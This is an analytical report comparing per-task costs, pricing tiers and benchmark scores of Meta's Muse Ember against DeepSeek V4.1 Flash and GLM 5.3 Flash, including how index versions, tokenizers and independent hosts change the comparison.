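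In the example agent session, Ember would no longer be cheaper than off-peak DeepSeek if its tokenizer produced 26 percent more tokens than DeepSeek's for the same text. A 25 percent difference, the increase Willison measured between two generations of Claude Haiku, would remove almost all of Ember's price advantage. For the routing calls, Ember would lose its advantage at 40 percent more tokens. GLM would have to use fewer than half as many tokens as Ember to match Ember's price in the agent session, which is unlikely for ordinary text. Ember's tokenizer could also produce fewer tokens than the others, which would increase its price advantage.

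Smaller differences in token counts matter near the points where the cheaper model or the price tier changes. If Ember's tokenizer produced 10 percent more tokens than DeepSeek's, off-peak DeepSeek would become cheaper once cached tokens exceeded about 29 times the fresh input plus 36 times the output, instead of 50 times the fresh input plus 100 times the output. Ignoring output, the required cached share of input would fall from 98 percent to just under 97 percent. If Ember's tokenizer produced 6 percent more tokens, a document that DeepSeek counts as 190,000 tokens would cross Meta's launch threshold, which would triple its price.

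A customer can measure this by sending the same sample of real work to each service and comparing the reported input token counts. Output is harder to compare because the models differ in how much they write. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* reports that Claude Opus wrote four times as many tokens as the GLM model while the company produced a comparable volume of code. If Ember wrote four times as much as GLM in the example agent session, the session would cost 5.4 cents instead of 2.4, slightly more than GLM's 5.2.

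## What a common test of cost per task found

On a common set of tasks, Ember cost about a quarter as much per task as either Chinese model and scored higher than both. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) lists costs per task, as of November 9, of 14 cents for Ember, 58 cents for GLM 5.3 Flash and 60 cents for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Most of GLM's extra cost probably comes from its expensive cached input. DeepSeek's model appears to have used about twice as many tokens as Ember, and the testing firm probably calculated its cost at peak rates. Off-peak, it would cost about twice as much as Ember.

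### How the Intelligence Index works

The tasks come from the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines test results into one score. Version 5 dates from October 2026. It has nine tests in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge), according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

| Test | Weight | What the model has to do |
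|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 15% | Produce business documents from large collections of files, in up to 500 turns |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Carry out workflows across simulated office apps, in up to 50 turns |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | Answer questions about long professional documents in a single reply |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Make changes to real open-source software, in up to 500 turns |
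| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Complete technical jobs by typing commands, in up to 500 steps |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 15% | Carry out scientific research workflows by typing commands, in up to 1,000 steps |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | Solve difficult physics problems |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 15% | Answer factual questions, or decline to answer when unsure |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | Answer very hard questions of reasoning and knowledge |

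Five of these tests, which together carry 60 percent of the weight, run the model as an agent. In the two Terminal-Bench tests, the agent's software never summarises or shortens the history it resends. Version 5 is therefore a fairly good test of how much long agent jobs cost, but not of brief routing calls, one of the uses Meta advertises for Ember.

The score is a weighted average of the nine results. Most are pass rates or something close to them, but AA-Briefcase uses an Elo rating, which comes largely from comparing pairs of submissions. The firm converts the rating by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so an Elo of 1,500 counts as 50 percent. A score of 36 therefore does not mean that a model completed 36 percent of the tasks.

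### From tokens to cost per task

When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced cost per task in June, it described a simple average, the total cost of running the index divided by the number of tasks. The firm's pages on individual models now define it as a weighted average, as in Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*:

cost per task = sum over all tests of (test's weight × test's total token cost ÷ test's number of tasks)

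The weighting has a large effect because the index contains many cheap questions and few expensive jobs. In version 5, AA-Omniscience supplies 3,000 of about 5,150 tasks but has 15 percent of the weight. FrontierCode has the same weight with 132 tasks.

In September, running the original V4.1 Flash through all the tests in an earlier version of the index cost $477, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Reasoning, Max Effort) vs. Grok 4.5 (high)*. Two of the tests alone had more than 8,000 questions, so a simple average would have been less than 6 cents per question, but the weighted cost per task was 27 cents. Cost per task is therefore closer to the price of a substantial agent job than to that of an average question, and it includes failed attempts as well as successful ones.

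Artificial Analysis takes the token counts from the company that serves each model. Each company counts with its own tokenizer, so the cost per task reflects any differences in how the models split text, as well as how much each model writes and how many steps it takes. A calculation from price lists has to assume that these are equal across models.

For the cached share of the input, the firm uses live measurements of how often the service typically finds a model's input in its cache, rather than the share from the test run. This makes the figure more representative of ordinary use, but Ember had only just been released, so there was probably little ordinary use to measure. Meta described its launch-day costs as estimates at proposed pricing. Its December chart still shows 13.6 cents for the November model.

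### The November results

The firm published rounded results, in which Ember and Claude Haiku 5.5 both score 36. Where available, the table uses more precise figures for the same tests from Meta's launch chart.

| Model and reasoning effort | Score | Cost per task | Cost relative to Ember at max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Ember, xhigh | 33.9 | $0.116 | 0.85 |
| Muse Ember, max | 35.8 | $0.136 | 1 |
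| GPT-6 Luna, max | 27.8 | $0.152 | 1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, max | 36.2 | $0.411 | 3.0 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 28 | $0.58 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, max | 33 | $0.60 | 4.4 |
| Muse Wonder, max | 44 | $6.95 | 51 |

Artificial Analysis places Ember on the efficiency frontier, also called the Pareto frontier, at both max and xhigh effort. A model is on this frontier if no other model scores at least as high for less money. On a chart of score against cost, the frontier is the line along the upper left edge. A customer who cares only about score and cost has no reason to choose a model below that line.

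Neither Chinese model is on the frontier. Ember at xhigh effort scored about a point higher than DeepSeek's model for a fifth of the cost. GLM is further from the frontier. Haiku at high effort scored 29.6 for 16 cents per task, slightly better than GLM, which cost more than three times as much.

Meta went further and claimed that Ember delivers more intelligence per dollar than Haiku or Luna "at any reasoning setting". This is doubtful if it means score divided by cost, because Luna at high effort scored 21.4 for 7.3 cents, or 293 points per dollar, while Ember at xhigh got 292. The ratio is not very useful anyway, since a model that scores 21 may be unable to do the job. The frontier avoids this problem by keeping score and cost separate.

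### How much comes from rates and how much from token use

The cost of a task depends on the rates charged and the number of tokens used. DeepSeek's published peak rates are 3 times Meta's launch rates for Ember on fresh input, 1.5 times on cached input and 2.4 times on output. If DeepSeek's model had used the same tokens as Ember, it would have cost at most 3 times as much. It actually cost 4.4 times as much, so it must have used at least 1.5 times as many tokens of some kind.

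The extra tokens don't necessarily mean extra work. If DeepSeek's service found less of the input in its cache, it would bill more of the same text as fresh input, at 50 times the cached rate, and this would look like heavier token use.

Artificial Analysis's September figures for the original V4.1 Flash give a better estimate. The model wrote an average of 89,000 tokens per task, which cost 10.7 cents at the peak rate. Input accounted for the other 16.3 cents of the 27-cent total. At Ember's rates, the same output would have cost 4.5 cents, and the input would have cost from 5.4 cents if none of it was cached to 10.9 cents if all of it was. DeepSeek's peak rates were therefore 1.8 to 2.7 times Ember's for this mix of tokens. If the mix in November was similar, DeepSeek's model used 1.6 to 2.5 times as many tokens as Ember.

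Artificial Analysis tested DeepSeek's October update in November. On nearly the same tests, the update produced 210 million output tokens, 17 percent fewer than the original's 253 million. Artificial Analysis still called it very verbose, because the median for comparable models was 140 million. The cost per task fell by only about a cent, partly because output accounted for only 40 percent of that cost.

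GLM's rates differ from Ember's mainly for cached input, which costs 7.5 times as much on GLM. If cached input made up half of Ember's bill, that difference alone would explain the whole gap in cost per task between the two models. Artificial Analysis says cached input makes up most of the cost in its agent tests, but that may not be true of Ember because its cached rate is so low.

A rough estimate from DeepSeek's September figures suggests that GLM's rates explain most of the gap but not all of it, if GLM uses a similar mix of tokens. If 95 percent of DeepSeek's input came from the cache, as in the records of real coding agents, the 16.3 cents per task paid for about 7.9 million input tokens and the 89,000 output tokens. Those tokens would cost about 33 cents at GLM's rates and 11 cents at Ember's, a ratio of 2.9. Cached input would make up two thirds of the cost with GLM and a quarter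 with Ember.

The same assumption about caching also narrows the estimate for DeepSeek's model.

| Compared with Ember at max | Effect of rates | Effect of token use | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 2.9 | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak | 2.4 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.2 |

The effect of token use is the part of the cost difference that the rates don't explain, so it includes any difference in cached shares. The split between rates and token use also depends on the assumed cached share. GLM's rates account for a factor of 2.2 if 90 percent of the input is cached, and 3.9 if 98 percent is. DeepSeek's estimated token use varies less with this assumption, from 1.8 to 2.1 times Ember's.

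Version 5 gives more weight to agent tests than the September version did, and more of the input in those tests is probably cached. If so, rates would explain more of GLM's gap and less of DeepSeek's, and the estimate of DeepSeek's token use would be higher.

If Z.ai matched Meta's cached rate and changed nothing else, GLM's cost per task would fall by nearly 60 percent on these assumptions, to about 24 cents. DeepSeek's cached rate is already close to Ember's, so cutting it would help much less. To catch up with Ember, DeepSeek's model would have to finish the same tasks with fewer tokens.

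Haiku's result supports the idea that token use matters as much as rates. Ember, Haiku and Luna have the same launch rates for short requests, except for cached input. Artificial Analysis reports that Ember's cached input is 60 percent cheaper than that of the other two, which puts their cached rate at $0.01. Each cached token therefore cost 2.5 times as much with Haiku as with Ember. Ember also wrote roughly a third as many output tokens as Haiku, so Haiku's output cost about 3 times as much in total. Together, these differences come close to explaining a threefold gap in cost per task. Haiku may also have read more text or incurred its surcharge on long prompts.

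A few months earlier, DeepSeek's discount on cached input had given it a price advantage. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested V4 Flash 0731, a predecessor of V4.1 Flash, and found it about 60 percent cheaper per task than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, with a score only one point lower. The firm said a key reason was DeepSeek's 98 percent discount on cached input, compared with 90 percent at most of the industry. Meta has removed most of that advantage by offering a 96 percent discount on a lower fresh-input price.

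### Peak hours, the surcharge and reasoning effort

The firm has not said which of DeepSeek's two sets of rates it used in November, but it probably used the peak rates listed on its September and October pages, $0.30 for fresh input and $1.20 for output. DeepSeek halves every rate outside peak hours, so the same tokens would cost 30 cents per task off-peak, 2.2 times as much as with Ember. A customer whose agents run evenly through the week would pay about 36 cents, or 2.7 times as much. The gap is fourfold for an office working normal hours in Beijing and about twofold for one in New York.

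Even the off-peak figure leaves DeepSeek's model well below the frontier, because Ember scores higher and costs less. If the firm used off-peak rates in November, the fourfold gap holds outside peak hours and is wider during them. In that case, DeepSeek's model would have used at least 2.9 times as many tokens of one or more kinds as Ember.

Ember's launch surcharge on requests above 200,000 input tokens could shift the comparison in DeepSeek's favour, since some of the agent tests allow hundreds of steps without trimming the history. Artificial Analysis lists only the ordinary rates for Ember. If it also used them for long requests, its figure of 14 cents per task is too low. For Ember to cost as much as off-peak DeepSeek, long requests would have to make up about 60 percent of Ember's bill at ordinary rates. That seems high for a whole set of tests, though a customer who runs very long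 sessions could reach it.

The firm tested DeepSeek's model at maximum effort, which is often an expensive way to gain a few points. Haiku's cost, for example, rises from 25 cents at xhigh to 41 cents at max for about two more points. DeepSeek found that a medium setting keeps most of the accuracy with well under half the tokens, which suggests that its model could be much cheaper at a small loss in score. The saving would be smaller if only the output shrank. With the September mix, halving the output would cut the off-peak cost from 30 cents to about 24. Shorter reasoning would probably also leave less history to resend, but the input would have to shrink considerably before DeepSeek's model matched Ember on cost. Its score would then probably be below 33.

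Cost per task also leaves out waiting time. On Z.ai's own service, GLM took 37.8 minutes per task, compared with a median of 13.3 minutes for comparable models, according to the Spanish edition of Artificial Analysis' page on the model, *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de GLM-5.3-Flash*. A customer who pays more than four times as much for GLM therefore does not get a faster result.

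### Why scores from different versions cannot be compared

On the version 5 tests, GLM scores lower than Ember and costs more than four times as much per task. Older pages give very different figures. In August, Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3-Flash Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gave the model a score of 57 at 9 cents per task, but those figures come from version 4.1.1 of the index. Comparing them with Ember's November result of 36 at 14 cents would wrongly make GLM look far more capable and a third cheaper.

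The table shows how results changed between versions. GLM 5.3 is Z.ai's larger model and has higher rates than GLM 5.3 Flash. Its earlier result comes from Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max) vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)*.

| Model | Index version | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 4.1.1 (August) | 57 | $0.09 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 5 (November) | 28 | $0.58 |
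| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, original, max | 4.3 (September) | 40 | $0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, max | 4.3.2 (October) | 45 | $0.26 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, max | 5 (November) | 33 | $0.60 |
| GLM 5.3, max | 4.3 (September) | 45 | $2.01 |
| GLM 5.3, max | 5 (November) | 32 | $5.01 |

DeepSeek's October update and the larger GLM 5.3 serve as controls because each appears under the same name before and after the change to version 5. DeepSeek's model lost 12 points, and its cost rose to 2.3 times its earlier level. The larger GLM lost 13 points, and its cost rose to 2.5 times, at unchanged rates for fresh input and output. Scores fell and costs rose because the tests had become harder and longer, not because the models had become worse or more wasteful within a few weeks.

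Artificial Analysis has since changed or removed all nine tests behind GLM's August score, according to its version history. In September it added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, removed GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and replaced two agent tests. With version 5 of the index, it added FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science and removed three more tests, including GDPval-AA, which covers work tasks from 44 occupations.

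Some of the revisions lower a model's score even if its answers stay the same, because they removed easy questions. The firm dropped 30 of the 70 problems in its physics test, leaving 40, because seven leading models solved those 30 in every attempt. It also removed factual questions that had become too easy.

The agent tests also make up more of the index now, 60 percent compared with 40 percent in version 4.3, and they allow longer runs. The version of Terminal-Bench in the August index stopped an agent after 250 rounds, half the present limit, and Terminal-Bench-Science allows 1,000 steps. As runs get longer, their input grows disproportionately.

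GLM's figures fit this explanation. Its total output fell from 150 million tokens in the August results to 124 million in November's, while its cost per task rose more than sixfold, so most of the increase must have come from input. Changes in rates explain little of the rise, because the firm already used GLM's full rates for fresh input and output in August, ignoring the launch discount, and GLM's cached rate was only about 15 percent lower than it is now. The change of tests was especially expensive for GLM because it added the kind of token for which Z.ai charges much more than its two competitors.

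For this reason, Raschka's (2026) gallery of model designs stores the index's version 5.0 and 4.3.2 scores separately. A model with only an old score appears as "N/A" under the new version. Raschka also points out that a difference in score can't show which design choice caused it, since training data and reasoning settings affect the result.

Small updates within a version change scores less than a new version does. After the August update, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that most models' scores had changed by less than a point, although Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7. A lead of two or three points, such as Ember's over DeepSeek's model, is therefore meaningful only when both scores come from the same update.

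### Muse Ember 1.1

In December, Meta reported that Ember 1.1 scored 40.8 at 7.7 cents per task, using the firm's data from version 5.0.2 of the index. In the same chart, the November model scored 36.1 and still cost 13.6 cents per task. Ember 1.1 therefore scored 4.7 points higher and cost 43 percent less.

The lower rates account for roughly 4.1 of the 5.9 cents saved. A cut of 30 percent on every kind of token would reduce 13.6 cents to 9.5. The further drop to 7.7 cents means that Ember 1.1 used about 19 percent fewer tokens, if the mix of token types stayed the same.

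This split depends on the cached-input rate and the surcharge on long requests. If Meta left the cached rate at $0.004 and cached input made up a quarter of the old bill, the new rates would save only 22 percent, and token use would have fallen by about 27 percent. Meta dropped the surcharge with version 1.1, so if the old figure of 13.6 cents included it, more of the saving comes from prices. If long requests made up 29 percent of the old bill, the price changes alone would explain the whole reduction.

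Meta's chart compares Ember 1.1 only with the November model, Haiku and Luna. Haiku's and Luna's scores moved by at most 0.4 points between the November and December charts, and their costs did not change, so it is reasonable to compare Ember 1.1 roughly with the Chinese models' November results. Ember 1.1 costs about an eighth as much per task as either Chinese model, or about a quarter as much as DeepSeek's at off-peak rates. It scores roughly 8 points higher than DeepSeek's model and 13 higher than GLM's. The only cheaper setting in the chart is Luna at high effort, which costs 7.3 cents per task and scores 21.5.

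## What tests of particular skills found

Ember does best at business workflows and at technical tasks done on the command line. It is worse than Claude Haiku 5.5 at changing real software, and it recalls fewer facts. How it compares with the two Chinese models on individual skills is less certain, because DeepSeek and Z.ai published their results before Ember existed, and Meta compared Ember only with Haiku and GPT-6 Luna. Artificial Analysis ran all three models through the same nine tests, and Ember had the highest composite score, but none of the three launches included directly comparable scores for individual skills. The closest comparison is on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Ember scored about 10 points more than DeepSeek reports for V4.1 Flash.

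### Business workflows

AutomationBench-AA is the test here that most closely resembles the work Meta sells Ember for. It has 657 tasks in finance, HR, marketing, operations, sales and support, according to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026). Zapier, a company that connects business applications, modelled the tasks on workflows that its customers automate. The agent works in simulated versions of 40 applications, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. It has to find out which commands each application accepts, and some of the records are irrelevant or misleading.

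When the agent stops, a program checks the data it left behind against objectives, which the agent had to achieve, and guardrails, which were true at the start and had to stay true. In a refund task, for example, paying the right customer would be an objective and leaving other accounts alone would be a guardrail.

Ember scored 68.1 percent on this test according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), but 37.8 percent according to Meta. The difference probably comes from the scoring rule. Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* defines the firm's score as the share of each task's objectives that a model completes without violating a guardrail. Breaking a guardrail seems to forfeit all credit for the task, since in July Claude Fable 5 completed 73 percent of objectives but scored only 48.6 percent. Meta's lower figure fits a stricter rule that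 counts only tasks completed in full. If Meta used that rule, Ember completed 37.8 percent of the tasks and earned about half the credit, on average, on the others.

The strict figure is more useful to a company that wants to leave an agent unattended, because someone has to find and finish any workflow the agent leaves half-completed. It also favors Meta more. Haiku scored 13.9 on it and Luna 20.2, so Ember finished nearly twice as many tasks as its closer rival. Ember's lead over Luna is almost 18 percentage points, which Deutscher incorrectly describes as 17 percent.

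On the more lenient measure, Ember did as well as the far more expensive Muse Wonder, which is good evidence for Meta's argument that a planner can hand routine steps to a smaller model. But results varied with the type of work. At the benchmark's launch in July, models completed about a third of the objectives in finance tasks and about 60 percent in support and operations.

Z.ai reports 48.8 for GLM 5.3 Flash on AutomationBench, a figure that the model reseller CometAPI repeats in *GLM-5.3-Flash*. This score should be compared with Ember's 68.1 rather than Meta's 37.8, because Z.ai seems to give partial credit. Z.ai gives its older GLM-5.2 a score of 26.2, close to the 27.8 that Artificial Analysis measured with partial credit, and a strict count would probably have been much lower. On that basis, GLM 5.3 Flash is about 19 points behind Ember. The comparison rests on a single matching pair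 of scores, and Z.ai may have used different tasks. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes a version with 47 tools instead of 40 applications, while Artificial Analysis runs a private set.

### Coding

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 jobs in areas such as software, machine learning, security and hardware. Automatic checks test whether each job is done. Ember's score of 40.9 percent corresponds to 27 of the 66 jobs.

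| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Ember 1.0 | – | 40.9% | Artificial Analysis |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | – | 32.8% | Artificial Analysis |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, original | 90.6% | 31.2% | DeepSeek |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 84.3% | – | Z.ai |

DeepSeek's figures come from a review by the website Build Fast with AI. As with the Intelligence Index, scores from different versions can't be compared, so GLM's 84.3 on version 2.1 does not put it ahead of Ember. On that version, GLM trails DeepSeek's model by about six points. If it also trailed on the harder jobs in version 4.0, GLM would score below 31 there, and the three models would rank as they do on the Intelligence Index.

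Ember leads DeepSeek's model by six or seven jobs. DeepSeek tested its own model and could choose the agent program, the reasoning effort and the time limits, so its score of 31.2 is unlikely to be an underestimate of what the September model could do. DeepSeek reports better scores for the October update, which may have narrowed the gap.

Z.ai's other coding results show a large improvement over its previous model. On DeepSWE, a set of longer software-engineering tasks, GLM 5.3 Flash scored 63.4, compared with 46.2 for GLM-5.2. DeepSeek's earlier V4 Flash 0731 scored 54.4, though possibly on a different version of the benchmark. Z.ai also reports that GLM scored 29.0 on an in-house coding test run inside Anthropic's Claude Code, just below Claude Opus 4.8 at 29.5. Some of these numbers are repeated in several places without independent confirmation. Hugging Face's *Add evaluation results*,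 for instance, adds scores to GLM's download page that the contributor took from Z.ai's own chart.

Results with the same test name are not always comparable. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of end-to-end agent tasks, Z.ai reports 26.3 for GLM, while Meta reports 61.6 for Ember and 57.1 for Luna. Luna and GLM have almost the same composite score, so the 31-point gap between them here looks more like a difference in version or scoring than in ability.

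Among the coding tests, Ember does worst against Haiku on FrontierCode 2.0, which measures whether a maintainer, the person responsible for an open-source project, would accept the model's change. Ember scored 27.2 percent, Haiku 34.9 and Luna 25.2. A maintainer can turn down code that works, perhaps because it is hard to read or alters something unrelated. Ember therefore looks better suited to running commands and fixing an environment than to writing code that goes straight into a product. If a stronger model or a person has to rewrite much of what Ember produces, its low price saves less money.

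### How the agent software changes the score

The program a model runs in determines which tools it has, what it sees of the project and how it recovers from errors. Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index tests models inside such programs. In November, Ember scored 46 in Meta's Muse Code, Haiku 37 in Claude Code and Luna 31 in OpenAI's Codex. Artificial Analysis attributes Ember's lead to its results on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and on SWE-Atlas-QnA, which tests answers to questions about a codebase. Even in Muse Code, Ember still trailed Haiku on FrontierCode.

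Each model ran in its own maker's program, so the index compares three pairs of model and program. It can't show how much of Ember's nine-point lead over Haiku would remain if a developer ran both in the same program, such as Cline.

Haiku's results on Terminal-Bench 4.0 suggest how much the agent program can affect a score. Artificial Analysis measured 32.8 percent in its standard setup. Meta lists 39.2 percent because its table uses the best published result with any agent program. Some of the six-point difference may be chance variation between runs. Meta deserves some credit for using the higher figure, which cuts Ember's lead from eight points to less than two, about one job in 66.

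The index also changed within a month. Meta's December table uses the newer version, on which Ember 1.0 scores 40 instead of the 46 it had in November, Haiku scores 30 and Luna scores 26. Ember 1.1 scores 46 on the newer version, six points more than Ember 1.0, although this is the same number Ember 1.0 had in November.

### Long documents and computer use

The data company Surge AI created GDP.pdf, the index's test of long documents. Artificial Analysis counts an answer only if it satisfies every criterion for that question. Ember and Luna both scored 22.8 percent and Haiku 20.8. Ember therefore has no advantage over Luna in work that Meta advertises it for. The questions call for professional judgement, so the scores don't show how often Ember would make mistakes in simpler work, such as copying dates from a contract.

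On AA-Briefcase, which tests how well models produce spreadsheets, presentations and memos, Haiku has an Elo rating of 1,574 and Ember 1,521. On the usual Elo scale, that 53-point gap means Haiku would win about 58 percent of comparisons. This is a modest advantage, in work that resembles an office assignment more than a task delegated to a subagent.

For GLM, the nearest published results include 62.4 on OfficeQA-Pro, a different test of office documents, which can't be converted into a GDP.pdf score.

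OSWorld measures how well a model can use a computer, operating desktop applications as a person would. According to Epoch AI, a research institute, the tasks in version 2.0 would take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours and have an average of about 27 weighted checkpoints each. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints met. The binary score counts only tasks in which the agent met every checkpoint.

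Meta tested the models on version 2.1. Ember and Haiku got about equally far on average, with partial scores of 69.5 and 68.9, but Ember completed 33.8 percent of tasks in full and Haiku 27.8 percent. Luna was well behind, with a partial score of 50.5 and 17.0 percent of tasks completed in full. GLM's AutomationBench result, which CometAPI describes as a measure of automated computer operation, is no substitute for an OSWorld score. AutomationBench agents send commands directly to the applications and never have to find a button on a screen.

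### Factual recall and declining to answer

On AA-Omniscience, which tests factual recall from memory, Ember answered 21.1 percent of the questions correctly and declined 64 percent. Its hallucination rate was 17.4 percent, which is a share of the questions it failed to answer correctly, not of all questions:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (all questions − correct answers)

Out of 1,000 questions, Ember therefore answered about 211 correctly and 137 wrongly, and declined about 640; the few others were probably partly correct. Haiku answered 34.7 percent correctly. Artificial Analysis puts Haiku's hallucination rate at twice Ember's, or roughly 227 wrong answers per 1,000 questions.

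Ember and Haiku were both right about 60 percent of the time when they answered, so Ember's low hallucination rate comes from answering less often. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)* explains that the firm's overall measure, the Omniscience Index, rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. Subtracting wrong answers from correct ones gives Ember about 7 points and Haiku about 12.

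Poor recall matters little for extraction, because the fact is in the document. A tendency to decline could matter more, and it could help. If Ember is unsure whether a clause sets a renewal date and leaves the field empty, the agent's software can detect the gap and send the contract to a stronger model, whereas a wrong date would be hard to detect. Declining is more of a problem in routing, because every message has to go somewhere. It will delay the job unless the developer has provided a default, such as a human queue or a second model.

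At the rates measured on AA-Omniscience, Ember would hand over about 226 more items per 1,000 than Haiku and make about 90 fewer mistakes. That trade-off is worthwhile if an undetected mistake is more than two and a half times as bad as a handover. Ember probably declines far less often when the text it is given contains the answer, so a developer would need to measure the handover and mistake rates on real documents before relying on this figure.

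### Speed and time per task

Ember took 3.1 minutes per task on the Intelligence Index as of November 10, according to an Artificial Analysis figure recorded in TrustList's software directory entry, *Muse Ember*. GLM took 37.8 minutes on Z.ai's own service, about twelve times as long. A planner that ran ten such tasks in sequence would wait about half an hour with Ember and more than six hours with GLM. If the tasks ran in parallel, it would wait about 3 minutes with Ember and 38 minutes with GLM.

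Artificial Analysis measured the October update of DeepSeek's model at 230 tokens per second, compared with 52 for GLM and a median of 78 for comparable open-weight models. But the model wrote roughly 74,000 tokens per task on the tests in use in October, which would take more than five minutes at that speed, not counting the time to read the input and run the tools. The tests have since become longer. DeepSeek's model is therefore probably slower than Ember per task and much faster than GLM.

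These times depend on the service as well as the model. They can change with the load on the maker's machines, and another company could run either Chinese model on faster hardware.

### Muse Ember 1.1 and Meta's choice of tests

Ember 1.1 improved on every test in Meta's December table, though unevenly. All figures below come from Meta, with every model at maximum effort.

| Test | Ember 1.1 | Ember 1.0 | Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
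|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench-AA, Meta's figures | 42.2 | 37.8 | 13.9 | 20.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 54.0 | 41.9 | 33.3 | 12.6 |
| FrontierCode 2.0.1 | 29.7 | 27.0 | 34.9 | 25.2 |
| GDP.pdf | 27.4 | 22.8 | 20.8 | 22.8 |
| OSWorld 2.1, binary | 39.1 | 33.8 | 27.8 | 17.0 |

The largest gain is on Terminal-Bench 4.1, which has the same 66 tasks as version 4.0 but revised checks. The FrontierCode score changed by less than three points, and Ember 1.1 is still five points behind Haiku on that test.

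The December table includes tests that were absent in November, and the original Ember scored below both Luna and Haiku on two of them. On the Agent Arena Index it scored 1,098, against 1,100 for Luna and 1,103 for Haiku. On Arena-3D it scored 1,577, against 1,586 for Luna and 1,630 for Haiku. Haiku ran both tests at high effort, which is below its maximum. Meta added these tests when it had a model that led on both, Ember 1.1. Deutscher's November count, in which Ember beat both rivals on seven of nine benchmarks, is accurate for those nine, but a different selection would have given a different count.

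### What early customers report

Yashodha Bhavnani, a vice-president at Box, praises Ember's accuracy, speed and token efficiency on Box's own Complex Work Eval. Bhavnani says Ember can review contracts, screen job candidates against a detailed brief, and flag borderline candidates who would still qualify as alternates. Saoud Rizwan, the founder of Cline, says Ember "excels at" subagent work such as coding and document analysis. Meta also names Oracle, Cloudflare and You.com among the partners that tried Ember before its release.

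Such reports can show that a company got the model to do a certain kind of work with its own data and software, which a public benchmark can't. They don't show how often the model failed, and Meta chose which customers to quote. Bhavnani's remark about token efficiency agrees with Artificial Analysis's finding that Ember writes about a third as much as Haiku. Rizwan's praise for its coding fits the Terminal-Bench result much better than the FrontierCode one. Box's testimony includes no score for Ember or any rival, although the company evidently has a test that could produce both. Scores on that test for Ember, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash would be more useful to a buyer than the endorsement.

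## What independent hosts charge for the open-weight models

Independent hosts often charge less for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash than the models' developers do. In October, at least one offer for DeepSeek's model undercut all three of Ember's launch rates. Even at such prices, both Chinese models would probably cost more per Intelligence Index task than Ember. The lowest advertised rates are a poor guide to the final bill, and they can change overnight. Renting hardware to run either model would save money only for a company with tens of thousands of agent sessions a day.

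### Why there is no single price

Both open-weight models carry the MIT licence, so any company can sell access to them without paying the maker. Each host chooses its own chips, settings and prices. On October 17, when DeepSeek released the 1017 update, OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017* (2026) listed DeepSeek as the only host. A day later, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), from the price tracker ModelIndex, listed eight independent hosts.

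Older models have more hosts. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (ModelIndex, 2026) listed 31 providers of the September version of V4.1 Flash on October 8, and *GLM 5.3 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (ModelIndex, 2026) listed 35 providers of GLM on October 12. Both counts are slightly too high because some companies appear twice. Thirteen of the 31 offers for DeepSeek's model charged less for fresh input than DeepSeek's own $0.15, and the lowest rate was $0.018. For GLM, 19 of the 35 offers were below Z.ai's $0.15, and the lowest was $0.032.

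The time of day affects this comparison. ModelIndex recorded DeepSeek's price at 05:17 UTC on a Thursday, in the two-hour gap between the company's peak periods. An hour later DeepSeek was charging $0.30, which was higher than 19 of the other offers.

Some hosts charge much more than the makers. The highest rates for V4.1 Flash on OpenRouter's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* page are $0.45 for fresh input and $1.80 for output. The page labels several low rates as discounts of 20 to 50 percent, so promotions explain part of the price difference between hosts. A host with idle chips may also accept any price that covers the extra cost of running them.

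### Why the lowest input rate misleads

ModelIndex listed the best price for V4.1 Flash as "$0.018 in / $0.18 out via Relace", but no host offered both rates. Relace charged $1.00 for output. The $0.18 rate came from Decart, which charged five times as much as Relace for input. The tracker's best price for GLM also mixed hosts, combining OpenInference's input rate of $0.032 with an output rate of $0.20 from other hosts. OpenInference charged $1.20 for output and gave no discount on cached input.

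The table shows what the agent session used earlier would cost under several real offers. The session has 100,000 fresh input tokens, 900,000 cached tokens and 20,000 output tokens. Rates are in dollars per million tokens, and the offers are sorted by fresh-input rate.

| Offer | Fresh input | Cached input | Output | Agent session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4.1 Flash from Relace | $0.018 | $0.010 | $1.00 | $0.031 |
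| GLM from OpenInference | $0.032 | $0.032 | $1.20 | $0.056 |
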